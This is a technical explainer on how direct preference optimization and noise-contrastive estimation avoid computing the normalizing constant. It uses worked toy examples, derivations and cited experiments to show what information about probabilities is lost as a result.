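# What preference and distribution-matching objectives lose when they cancel the normalizing constant

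## What is the normalizing constant, and how does direct preference optimization avoid it?

A normalizing constant is the number by which a set of positive weights is divided to turn them into probabilities. If three outcomes have weights of 2, 1 and 1, the constant is their sum, 4, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The constant is also called the partition function, a term from statistical physics, and is usually written Z. A model that gives every outcome a positive weight without ensuring that the weights sum to one is called an unnormalized model or, often in machine learning, an energy-based model. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) explains that such models can take almost any form but are hard to train because the constant is unknown.

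The normalizing constant matters for AI alignment because it is part of the ideal result of preference training. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Ideally, this produces a reweighted copy of the original model, in which the old probability of each response is multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's quality. Each of these weights is easy to compute, but turning one into a probability requires dividing it by the normalizing constant, which is the sum of the weights of every response the model could give. Nobody can compute that sum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that avoids it by comparing two responses to the same prompt. The constant is the same for both, so it subtracts out. This makes training much simpler,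 but it also removes the information the constant carried from the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### A sum over every possible text

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and s(x,y) for whatever score a model gives the response. Exponentiating the score makes it positive, and dividing by the sum makes it a probability:

p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(s(x,y))

Z(x) doesn't vary with the response y, but it can differ greatly from one prompt x to the next. Adding 5 to the score of every response multiplies each weight and Z(x) by e⁵, so the probabilities don't change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that only relative scores affect the probabilities.

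The normalizing constant is hard to compute because it is a sum of so many terms. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng et al., 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates texts of 40 tokens, about two sentences. The sum over all such texts has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸.

An ordinary language model avoids this by normalizing one token at a time. At each step it scores the 50,096 candidates for the next token and divides by the sum of their weights. Over forty steps, that adds up to about two million terms. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares computing Z this way to repaying a debt in small installments, and computing it for a model that scores whole texts to repaying the debt in a single balloon payment.

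In principle, the reweighted model can also be normalized one token at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that every model of whole texts has exactly one token-by-token counterpart, and vice versa. But the right score for a first token includes both its immediate reward and the logarithm of a sum over everything that could follow it, so computing the scores means working backward from the ends of all possible texts. The value this computation produces at the prompt is log Z(x), so the conversion moves the work of normalizing into the token scores without reducing it.

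Blondel and colleagues cap the length of a response, which keeps the sum finite, though still enormous. In *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, Lin and McCarthy (2022) argue that for expressive sequence models in general, Z can be uncomputable and may have no good estimator, even a randomized one. Their proof uses a deliberately pathological model, so it rules out a guarantee for the whole class but doesn't show that the constant behind any actual chatbot can't be estimated.

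One might also hope to drop Z from the formulas and carry on. That fails, and *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) has a tidy illustration of why. Take a bell curve centered on zero with unknown width σ, and n data points x₁ to xₙ. The log-likelihood, the usual measure of how well the curve fits, is

−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ xᵢ²

The first term comes from the partition function and falls as the width σ grows. The second comes from the weights and rises. The best width balances the two. Without the first term, the best width would be infinite, because a flatter curve gives every data point a larger weight and no term would penalize the widening. Z keeps the total probability fixed, so giving more to one outcome means taking it from others. Any method that skips computing Z needs another way to enforce this tradeoff.

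### The distribution that preference training aims at

Preference data consist of a prompt and two responses, with a note of which one a person liked better. To get from such choices to a number for quality, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

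Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), not the width of the bell curve. If one response has exp(r) = 2 and the other has exp(r) = 1, people choose the first two times in three. If the rewards are equal, they choose each response half the time. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the recorded choices. Then they train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to produce responses that score well, while penalizing it for moving away from where it began. The starting point is the reference policy, π_ref. In practice, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it is the model after an initial round of training on good demonstrations.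 For a given prompt the policy π should maximize

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses that π itself produces. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward function and perfect training. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the average reward. The paper cites experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks in which maximizing reward made a model's output less fluent and more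 repetitive.

With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra find it. Start by writing both averages as sums:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

The square bracket holds a positive weight for each response. These weights don't sum to one, so call their sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

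Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now put Z(x) π*(y|x) in place of the bracket. The sum splits in two:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero, so π* is the optimum. It is called the tilted distribution because it is the reference policy tilted toward high reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In their view, preference training approximates this posterior.

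It follows that β log Z(x) is the highest value of J that any policy can reach on that prompt. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so training should raise the probability of a response, however high its reward is, only if its exp(r/β) is above that average.

### Three responses

A toy case shows this in numbers. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

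| Response | Reference probability | exp(r) | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.476 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.381 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 2.1 | 1.000 |

The rewards are the logarithms: 0.693 for A, 0 for B and 1.386 for C. A policy that always answered C would have the highest average reward, 1.386, but its KL penalty of 1.609 would bring J down to −0.223. The unchanged reference policy gives J = 0.624, and the tilted distribution gives J = 0.742, which is log 2.1, as expected.

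People prefer A to B two times in three, yet A's correct probability falls from 0.5 to 0.476. This is because A's factor of 2 is slightly below the average of 2.1, which C pulls up. Most people who saw only comparisons of A with B would expect training to make A more common.

Whether A's probability should rise or fall depends on C's reward. If exp(r) for C were 1 instead of 4, Z would be 1.5 and A's optimal probability would be 0.667, so A should rise well above its starting probability instead of falling. The A–B comparisons would be the same in both cases, with A winning two in three. They determine the ratio of A to B in the optimum, but we also need Z to know whether A should rise or fall. With only three responses, we could compare C with A as well, and the ratios would determine all three probabilities because they must sum to one. This doesn't work with 10¹⁸⁸ responses, because almost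 all of them never appear in any comparison.

### How DPO makes the constant disappear

RLHF reaches for π* indirectly, through a separate reward model and then reinforcement learning. The derivation of DPO runs the same formula in the opposite direction: instead of asking which policy is best for a reward, it asks for which reward a policy would be best. Take the logarithm of the tilted distribution:

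log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This is still no use for training, because the unknown Z(x) is sitting in it. But Bradley-Terry needs only differences. Write y_w for the response that the person chose (the winner) and y_l for the one rejected (the loser), and subtract:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β log Z(x)

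Here is where the constant goes. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains contains only probabilities of two particular texts, and a language model can compute those exactly. Put the remainder into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

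The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and to choose θ so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible. That means minimizing, on average over the data,

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, which scores a response by how much more or less likely the policy makes it than the reference policy does. This explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF holds four models in memory and DPO holds two.

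In the toy case, the implicit rewards at the optimum are −0.049 for A, −0.742 for B and 0.644 for C, while the true rewards are 0.693, 0 and 1.386. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by 0.742, the logarithm of Z, so the differences between rewards are correct. A leads B by 0.693 in both cases, so the predicted chance that A beats B is still two in three. A's implicit reward is correctly negative, because its probability has to fall below what the reference model gives it.

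*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) states that the derivation requires a policy flexible enough to take any form, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and compared responses drawn from that reference policy. It also proves that the link between reward and policy no longer strictly holds once training has constraints, including early stopping. All practical training has constraints, so the algebra above is exact for an idealized policy, but how well it describes a real network is a separate question.

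### A proper policy, and a loss that sees only ratios

The policy π_θ that DPO trains is an ordinary language model, so it normalizes its probabilities at every token before, during and after training. The constant Z that cancels in the derivation belongs to the target π*, so cancelling it doesn't leave the policy unnormalized. If A becomes less likely, other outputs become more likely by the same total amount, whatever loss the developers use.

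The loss has no term for the total probability of the two compared responses. If you double both π_θ(y_w|x) and π_θ(y_l|x), or divide both by a thousand, L_DPO stays the same. You therefore can't tell from the loss whether the two responses account for most of the model's probability or only a tiny share.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats DPO as a classifier that picks the winner out of a pair. When the labels allow for a little error, minimizing the loss requires only that the winner's probability be a certain multiple of the loser's, which gives one equation for two unknowns. In the paper's worked example, the reference policy gives the winner 0.02 and the loser 0.01, and the required multiple is 20. A policy with 0.4 and 0.02 satisfies this, as does one with 0.001 and 0.00005. (The last figure is printed as 0.0002, which must be a slip because it gives a multiple of 5.)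 The loss is equally low for both policies, although the pair holds 42% of all probability under the first and about 0.1% under the second.

The probabilities sum to one in both cases, so normalization doesn't determine which one occurs. In the second case, the missing probability has moved to other responses, and the loss contains no information about which ones or whether they are any good. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly notes that DPO optimizes the margin between two responses without directly constraining their absolute probabilities or where the rest of the probability goes. Likewise, in the A, B, C case, the tilted distribution is only one of many policies that fit the A–B comparisons perfectly.

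DPO's loss does not determine the total, which depends partly on the starting point, the network's architecture and when training stops. These may produce a reasonable total, but a low loss is not evidence that they did.

### Other ways around the sum, and what can go missing

Taking differences is one of four ways to avoid computing Z. It works for DPO because every training example contains two responses to the same prompt. A loss that scores a single response has nothing to subtract, so it must handle the constant another way.

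Another approach is to take derivatives. Score matching, which *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (2025) traces to Hyvärinen's 2005 work, fits the slope of the log-probability as the data point changes. Log Z doesn't depend on the data point, so its slope is zero. In noise-contrastive estimation, log Z is instead learned as an extra parameter while the model is trained to distinguish real data from artificial noise. Z can also be estimated from a sample of the base model's outputs, because it is an average over those outputs. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes this method for language models.

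These devices don't all discard the same thing, and it helps to have separate words for what can go missing.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Comparisons of A with B can identify the difference between their rewards but not the level of those rewards, because adding 5 to both wouldn't change anyone's choice. Identifiability also depends on the method. *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024) observes that score matching, unlike noise-contrastive estimation, leaves the normalizing constant unidentifiable.

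Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities or scores and the frequencies or values they stand for. If a model gives A a two in three chance of beating B, A should win about two thirds of such comparisons. Calibration also applies to the policy's probabilities for whole responses. Whether 0.476 is the right probability for A is a separate question from whether A's lead over B is right.

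Coverage is the extent to which the training responses include what the trained or optimal policy would produce. In the toy case, a dataset of A–B comparisons has poor coverage because the optimal policy answers C 38% of the time. A million such comparisons could give the gap between A and B to several decimal places, and a perfectly calibrated forecast of which one people will choose, but would provide no information about C.

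## What can be estimated when the constant is never computed?

If nobody can compute the normalizing constant, one option is to treat it as one more unknown and fit it to the data along with the rest of the model. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, doesn't allow this. Suppose a model gives outcome y the log-probability s(y) + c, where s(y) is its score and the free number c stands in for −log Z. The log-likelihood of n data points is then

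Σᵢ s(yᵢ) + nc

Raising c by 1 raises this total by n, whatever the data are. The apparent fit improves without limit as c grows, so the best c is infinite.

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) avoids this problem by training the model to tell real data from random noise (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010). The model classifies too much noise as real if c is too large, and too much real data as noise if c is too small, so c has a finite best value. Under conditions set out below, that value is −log Z.

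### Telling data from noise

For every real item, draw ν items from a noise distribution p_n that is easy to sample and has a known formula. Mix them all together and pick one. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability that the item is real is

h(y) = exp(s(y) + c) / [exp(s(y) + c) + ν p_n(y)]

This is a logistic classifier whose log-odds are s(y) + c − log p_n(y) − log ν. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the correct labels:

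J = E_data[log h(y)] + ν E_noise[log(1 − h(y))]

Raising c increases h(y) for every y, which raises the first average and lowers the second. To find where the two balance, suppose that data and noise are unlimited and that the score can take any form. Write p_d for the true distribution of the data. Each outcome y then contributes

p_d(y) log h(y) + ν p_n(y) log(1 − h(y))

An expression of the form a log h + b log(1 − h) is largest at h = a/(a + b), so the best classifier has h(y) = p_d(y) / [p_d(y) + ν p_n(y)]. Setting this equal to the model's formula for h(y) gives exp(s(y) + c) = p_d(y). The true probabilities sum to one, so the fitted ones do too, and c = −log Z. The objective needs no separate normalization constraint, because an unnormalized model predicts the labels less well.

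The three-response case from the last section gives a numerical check. Suppose the optimal policy supplies the data and the reference policy supplies an equal amount of noise. Response A makes up 47.6% of the data and 50% of the noise, so the odds that a given A came from the data are 0.952. The odds are 0.476 for B and 1.905 for C. These are the values of exp(r) for A, B and C (2, 1 and 4) divided by 2.1. A classifier that has the correct rewards and can adjust only c will fit these odds at c = −log 2.1 ≈ −0.742.

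The derivation needs noise wherever there is data. If the noise never included C, every C in the mixture would be real, and h would be 1 for C whatever its score. A and B would still get the right probabilities, but J would contain no information about C's score. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, give the extreme example of noise made up of negative numbers, which can't help estimate a distribution over positive ones. They prove that if the noise does cover the data and the model family contains the true distribution, the estimates of both the parameters and the constant converge to the right values as the samples grow. The proof assumes regularity conditions like those for maximum likelihood.

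Z is a function of the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood needs its value or gradient at every setting that training passes through. NCE saves work because it needs only one number, the value of log Z at the parameters where training ends. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (2026) derives NCE from a scoring rule that contains the normalizing constant, by replacing −log Z with a free parameter.

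### The same estimate in older methods

When the scores are fixed, only the constant remains to be estimated. Statisticians and physicists had worked on this problem for decades before NCE, and *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) explains how their methods are related.

Importance sampling averages exp(s(y))/p_n(y) over noise samples, and that average estimates Z. The last section's formula for Z as the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses is an example. Reverse importance sampling uses the data instead. It averages p_n(y)/exp(s(y)), which estimates 1/Z, and then inverts the result, which tends to overestimate Z. Bridge sampling uses both sets of samples:

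Z = E_noise[exp(s(y)) / D(y)] / E_data[p_n(y) / D(y)], where D(y) = exp(s(y)) + ν Z p_n(y)

Z appears on both sides, so one starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. This choice of D is optimal for bridge sampling. Setting the derivative of J with respect to c to zero gives the same equation, so for fixed scores, NCE and optimal bridge sampling produce the same estimate of Z. Martino shows that this estimate also coincides with reverse logistic regression, and connects it to Bennett's acceptance ratio, a technique from statistical mechanics for comparing the free energies of two physical systems.

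NCE estimates the constant from samples, without summing over all outcomes, so its estimate of Z has a margin of error. In *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models*, Sonobe, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026) give Z a prior distribution, as they would any unknown parameter. Their method returns a range of plausible values for both Z and the model's other parameters.

The equivalence holds only when the scores are fixed. Martino tested a variant that ignores which samples were data and which were noise. Under ideal conditions it gave the best estimates of the constant Z, but its estimates of the other parameters depended strongly on the choice of noise, so a method that estimates Z well may not fit the rest of the model well.

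### A separate constant for every prompt

In a language model, Z(x) varies by prompt, so a single free number c can't represent all its values. Ma and Collins (2018) showed in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that the effect on NCE depends on which of two versions one uses.

In both versions, each training example has a prompt x, its true response y₀, and K noise responses y₁ to y_K from p_n. Both correct the score for how common a response is in the noise: s̄(x,y) = s(x,y) − log p_n(y). The ranking objective trains the model to pick the true response out of the set, by maximizing the average of

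log [ exp(s̄(x,y₀)) / Σₖ exp(s̄(x,yₖ)) ], with k running from 0 to K

The binary objective classifies the responses one at a time. It maximizes the average of

log g(x,y₀) + Σₖ log(1 − g(x,yₖ)), with k running from 1 to K

where g(x,y) = exp(s̄(x,y) − γ) / [exp(s̄(x,y) − γ) + K]

Here γ is a free parameter that replaces log Z and is the same for every prompt. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves the ranking objective unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction, but it changes every g in the binary objective.

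Ma and Collins consider two assumptions about the model. The weaker is that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities after normalization, p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y))/Z(x). The stronger is that some setting gives p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y) − γ) with the same γ for all prompts, so the model can be self-normalized. Their main theorem shows that the ranking objective is consistent under the weaker assumption for any K, even K = 1, meaning that the estimated distribution converges to the true one as the training data grow. The binary objective is consistent under the stronger assumption but can be inconsistent under the weaker one.

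The stronger assumption imposes one equation per prompt, and the model has only its d parameters and γ to satisfy them all. With the 50,096-token vocabulary from the last section, three-token contexts alone give about 126 trillion equations.

A small example from the paper shows the failure. There are two equally common prompts and two possible responses:

| Prompt | Weight of y₁ | Weight of y₂ | Z(x) | True probability of y₁ |
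|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

The model has one parameter for the weight of 1 and another shared by all three weights of 3. The noise distribution gives each response probability 1/2. Under the binary objective, each weight divided by exp(γ) should equal the probability of its response. For the shared weight, that probability is 0.75 in one case and 0.5 in the other two, so the fitted value is their average, 7/12. The fitted value for the other weight is 1/4, which is correct. The model's odds of y₁ against y₂ for prompt x₁ are then 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, so it gives y₁ a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. More data or more noise samples won't correct this error. The ranking objective gives the right probabilities for both prompts because it uses only the ratio of weights within each prompt.

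### Why the ranking objective works, and what it leaves out

The proof uses Bayes' rule again. Given a prompt x and K + 1 responses in random order, one real and the others noise, the true probability that yₖ is the real one is proportional to p(yₖ|x)/p_n(yₖ). The model's probability is proportional to exp(s̄(x,yₖ)), which equals Z(x) p(yₖ|x)/p_n(yₖ) at the true parameters. Z(x) is the same for every response, so it cancels, and the model's probabilities match the true ones. With unlimited data, the ranking objective measures how closely the two sets of probabilities agree, averaged over all possible sets of responses. The true parameters therefore maximize it.

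No wrong distribution does equally well if the noise gives every response some probability, as Ma and Collins assume. Every possible set of responses then contributes to the average, so a maximizer has to match the true probabilities on all of them. Matching them on a set with one copy of a response y and K copies of another response y′ fixes the difference s(x,y) − s(x,y′). The differences for all pairs of responses together determine p(y|x).

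The ranking objective determines only score differences, so the fitted scores carry no information about Z(x). Turning them into probabilities still requires a sum over all the responses, which is the last step of Ma and Collins's algorithm. That sum is feasible when a response is a single word but not when it's a whole text. The binary objective avoids this step when the stronger assumption holds, because exp(s(x,y) − γ) is then already the probability. When the assumption fails, the binary objective can converge to the wrong distribution, even where the ranking objective can recover the right one up to the factor Z(x).

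One could fix the binary objective by giving each prompt its own free constant, but then the number of parameters grows with the number of prompts. Ma and Collins note that the designers of an early neural language model considered this but set all the constants to zero instead, and reported that it worked well but couldn't explain why. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) faced the same choice in reinforcement learning in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*. They used the ranking objective to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, because each combination of state and action has its own constant.

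The theorem matters less when nobody needs the probabilities. Word2vec, for example, was designed to represent words as useful vectors. It uses a binary objective, and its implied probabilities are guaranteed to converge to the right values only if the constant is the same for every word.

### The two objectives in experiments

Ma and Collins first tested the theory on artificial data with 100 possible labels, 16,000 training examples and 32 noise samples for each example. They varied the number of distinct inputs from 100 to 400. When the binary objective used a single constant for all inputs, the learned distribution's KL divergence from the true one was 0.19 with 100 inputs and 0.26 with 400. Giving each input its own constant greatly reduced the error, but the error still grew with the number of inputs because there were more constants to estimate. The ranking objective's error didn't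 depend on the number of inputs.

They then trained language models of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The models were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for sequences. The table gives perplexity on test data, where lower is better. A perplexity of N means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if N words were equally likely. Both NCE objectives used 1,600 noise samples per example.

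| Training objective | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the first three rows, the binary objective has the best result at every size, although a quick reading of the theorem suggests it should have lost. Ma and Collins suggest that these networks are flexible enough to make Z(x) nearly constant, so the stronger assumption roughly holds. To test this, they added a penalty on the square of log Z(x), which pushes every prompt's constant toward 1. The penalty improved maximum likelihood by 6.1 points for the small model, and ranking by almost as much. With it, ranking did best for the medium and large models, while the binary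 objective remained slightly better for the small one.

Maximum likelihood normalizes exactly, so it doesn't need Z(x) to be constant, yet the penalty helped it too. Much of the binary objective's early lead therefore probably came from a side effect of holding Z(x) steady, which kept the networks from overfitting. The result is reassuring about using the binary objective to predict single words, but it doesn't show that Z(x) would stay nearly constant in a model that scores whole responses.

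### How much noise, and what kind

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data. With finite data, the size of the error depends on how much noise there is and where it comes from.

Ma and Collins prove that both objectives approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood as K grows. The gap in mean squared error is at most a constant divided by √K for ranking and a constant divided by K for binary. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ranking needs more noise samples. An older method that approximates the gradient of the likelihood by importance sampling is biased at any finite K, whereas NCE is consistent even at K = 1.

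A realistic amount of noise can bring the estimate close to maximum likelihood. Gutmann and Hyvärinen find that, when the model is already normalized and the noise has the same distribution as the data, the squared error is 1 + 1/ν times the best achievable, where ν is the number of noise samples per data point. Using one sample doubles the error, while using ten adds only 10%. Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its correlations, and using as much of it as computation allows.

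That advice assumes that data are scarce and noise takes little compute to generate. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, consider the opposite case, in which data are plentiful but a computer can process only T samples in total, so adding noise samples means using fewer data points. With ν noise samples per data point, there are T/(1 + ν) data points, and dividing the factor 1 + 1/ν by that number gives an error proportional to (1 + ν)²/(νT). This expression is smallest with an even split, where it equals 4/T, and rises to 12.1/T with ten noise samples per data point.

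Noise that copies the data usually isn't the best noise. When the data follow a bell curve centered on zero with unknown variance, Chehab and colleagues find that the best bell-shaped noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. If the noise can have any shape and there is far more noise than data, its optimal density is proportional to p_d(y)·|y² − σ²|, where σ² is the true variance. This density is zero one standard deviation from the center, where samples are uninformative because a small change in the variance barely changes the height of the data's curve. Useful noise falls where data are common and where their density changes most as the parameter changes. When the noise differs from the data, the best share of noise in the combined sample is generally below half.

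*Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that noise designed for the case where nearly all samples are noise also works well at other proportions. Still, these results are hard to use. Chehab and colleagues study bell curves with one unknown parameter and assume normalized models, so errors in estimating the constant don't enter the calculation. The formula for the best noise also requires the distribution one is trying to learn. Sonobe and colleagues cite the finding but don't pursue it. They describe noise close to the data as common practice, and start from a simple choice such as a uniform distribution.

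### When data and noise barely overlap

Noise that is too easy to distinguish from data harms the estimate more than noise that is slightly suboptimal. Suppose the true log-odds that a data point is real are 30, and the model puts them at 10. The model's loss on that point is log(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.000045. Correcting the mistake could reduce the loss by no more than that, even though the model's estimate of the ratio of data to noise probability is too low by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million.

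Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, it appeared once the KL divergence between data and noise passed about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For the 40-token texts of the last section, that would average only half a nat per token.

Their simplest demonstration rules out every other likely cause of the error. The data come from a bell curve with a width of 10⁻⁶, and the noise from one with a width of 1. The classifier has the right form and a single adjustable parameter, and the researchers set its constant term to the true value. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the truth. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The coverage condition holds, since the noise gives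 some probability to every point, but almost none of the 10,000 noise samples fall close enough to the data to be informative.

Poor overlap also makes the loss surface flat. The derivative of J with respect to c is E_data[1 − h(y)] − ν E_noise[h(y)], and the derivatives for the other parameters contain the same two factors, 1 − h on the data and h on the noise. When the classifier is almost perfect, both factors are close to zero, so training becomes very slow even if the estimated ratio is still badly wrong. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes a remedy that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021 for exponential families, a class of models that includes the bell curve. They rescale each training step so that it doesn't shrink with the slope, and they replace the logistic loss with an exponential one.

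Rhodes and colleagues' own remedy is to divide the gap into smaller ones. They construct intermediate datasets by gradually blending data samples with noise samples, then train a classifier between each neighboring pair. If p₀ is the data distribution, p_m is the noise, and the others lie between them, then

p₀(y)/p_m(y) = [p₀(y)/p₁(y)] × [p₁(y)/p₂(y)] × … × [p_{m−1}(y)/p_m(y)]

Each classifier has a hard task, so each ratio on the right is easier to estimate accurately, and their product gives the ratio on the left. In the bell-curve test, this method did better with 100 samples than ordinary NCE did with 100,000. Each classifier trains on samples from its own part of the chain, but the final formula applies all of them to the same y. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments but say it deserves further study.

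They also trained models of handwritten digits with three kinds of noise and measured the fit in bits per pixel, where lower is better. Gaussian noise scored 2.01 by itself. Ordinary NCE with that noise barely improved on this, with three estimates between 1.96 and 2.01, while the telescoping method reached 1.35 to 1.39.

The second kind of noise was more elaborate and scored 1.40 by itself. The trained model scored 1.33 when evaluated with the constant that NCE had learned, an apparent improvement. Two estimates that didn't rely on that constant gave 1.45 and 1.48, both worse than the noise, so the error in the learned constant was large enough to make a failed model look successful. The third kind of noise came from a strong neural model that already scored 1.12. Ordinary NCE and the telescoping method both improved that to about 1.09.

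## Do these guarantees apply to direct preference optimization?

The guarantees apply only in part. DPO's loss is a ranking objective with two candidates. For a single prompt, its minimum is the tilted distribution if the comparisons link every possible response to every other, there are enough labels to estimate how often each response wins, and the policy can represent any distribution. In practice, many preference datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt, and no real network can represent every distribution.

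### DPO as a ranking loss

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) derived DPO from noise-contrastive estimation in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They start from responses that have numerical rewards, such as ratings out of ten, and aim for a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α). Their α sets the strength of the tilt, as β did in the earlier formulas. Their β only scales the implicit reward r_θ(x,y).

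As in Ma and Collins's ranking objective, the task is to pick one response out of K, here the one that came from the target policy when the others came from the reference policy. Z(x) cancels as before, and the chance that response i is the right one is

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

The InfoNCA loss trains the policy to reproduce these chances:

L_InfoNCA = −Σᵢ wᵢ log [ exp(r_θ(x,yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r_θ(x,yⱼ)) ]

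Nobody can sample from the target, so all K responses come from the reference policy, and the weights wᵢ correct for the difference between the two distributions. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the minimum is at r_θ = r/α + C(x), where C(x) can be any function of the prompt.

NCA is the binary counterpart. It classifies responses one at a time:

L_NCA = −Σᵢ [ wᵢ log σ(r_θ(x,yᵢ)) + (1/K) log σ(−r_θ(x,yᵢ)) ]

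The first term pushes each implicit reward up and the second pushes it down. In theory they balance at r_θ = r/α − log Z(x), which leaves no free constant.

Ma and Collins's theorem covers the binary objective only when the model is self-normalized. A language model is self-normalized automatically when β = 1, because exp(r_θ) is then π_θ/π_ref, whose average over the reference policy's responses is always 1. Normalization also determines C(x) when the training data include every response. The policy's probabilities can then sum to one only if C(x) = −log Z(x), so InfoNCA and NCA have the same ideal solution. If the data omit some responses, the two losses constrain the probabilities of the included responses differently.

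One reason NCA's guarantee is weaker than InfoNCA's in practice is that NCA must estimate Z(x) from the K responses at hand. In the A, B, C case, suppose α = β = 1 and there are unlimited pairs (K = 2) from the reference policy. InfoNCA is still exact, because the correct policy matches the weights in every pair. NCA's minimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.517, 0.214 and 0.269 instead of the correct 0.476, 0.143 and 0.381, so A becomes more likely when it should become less likely.

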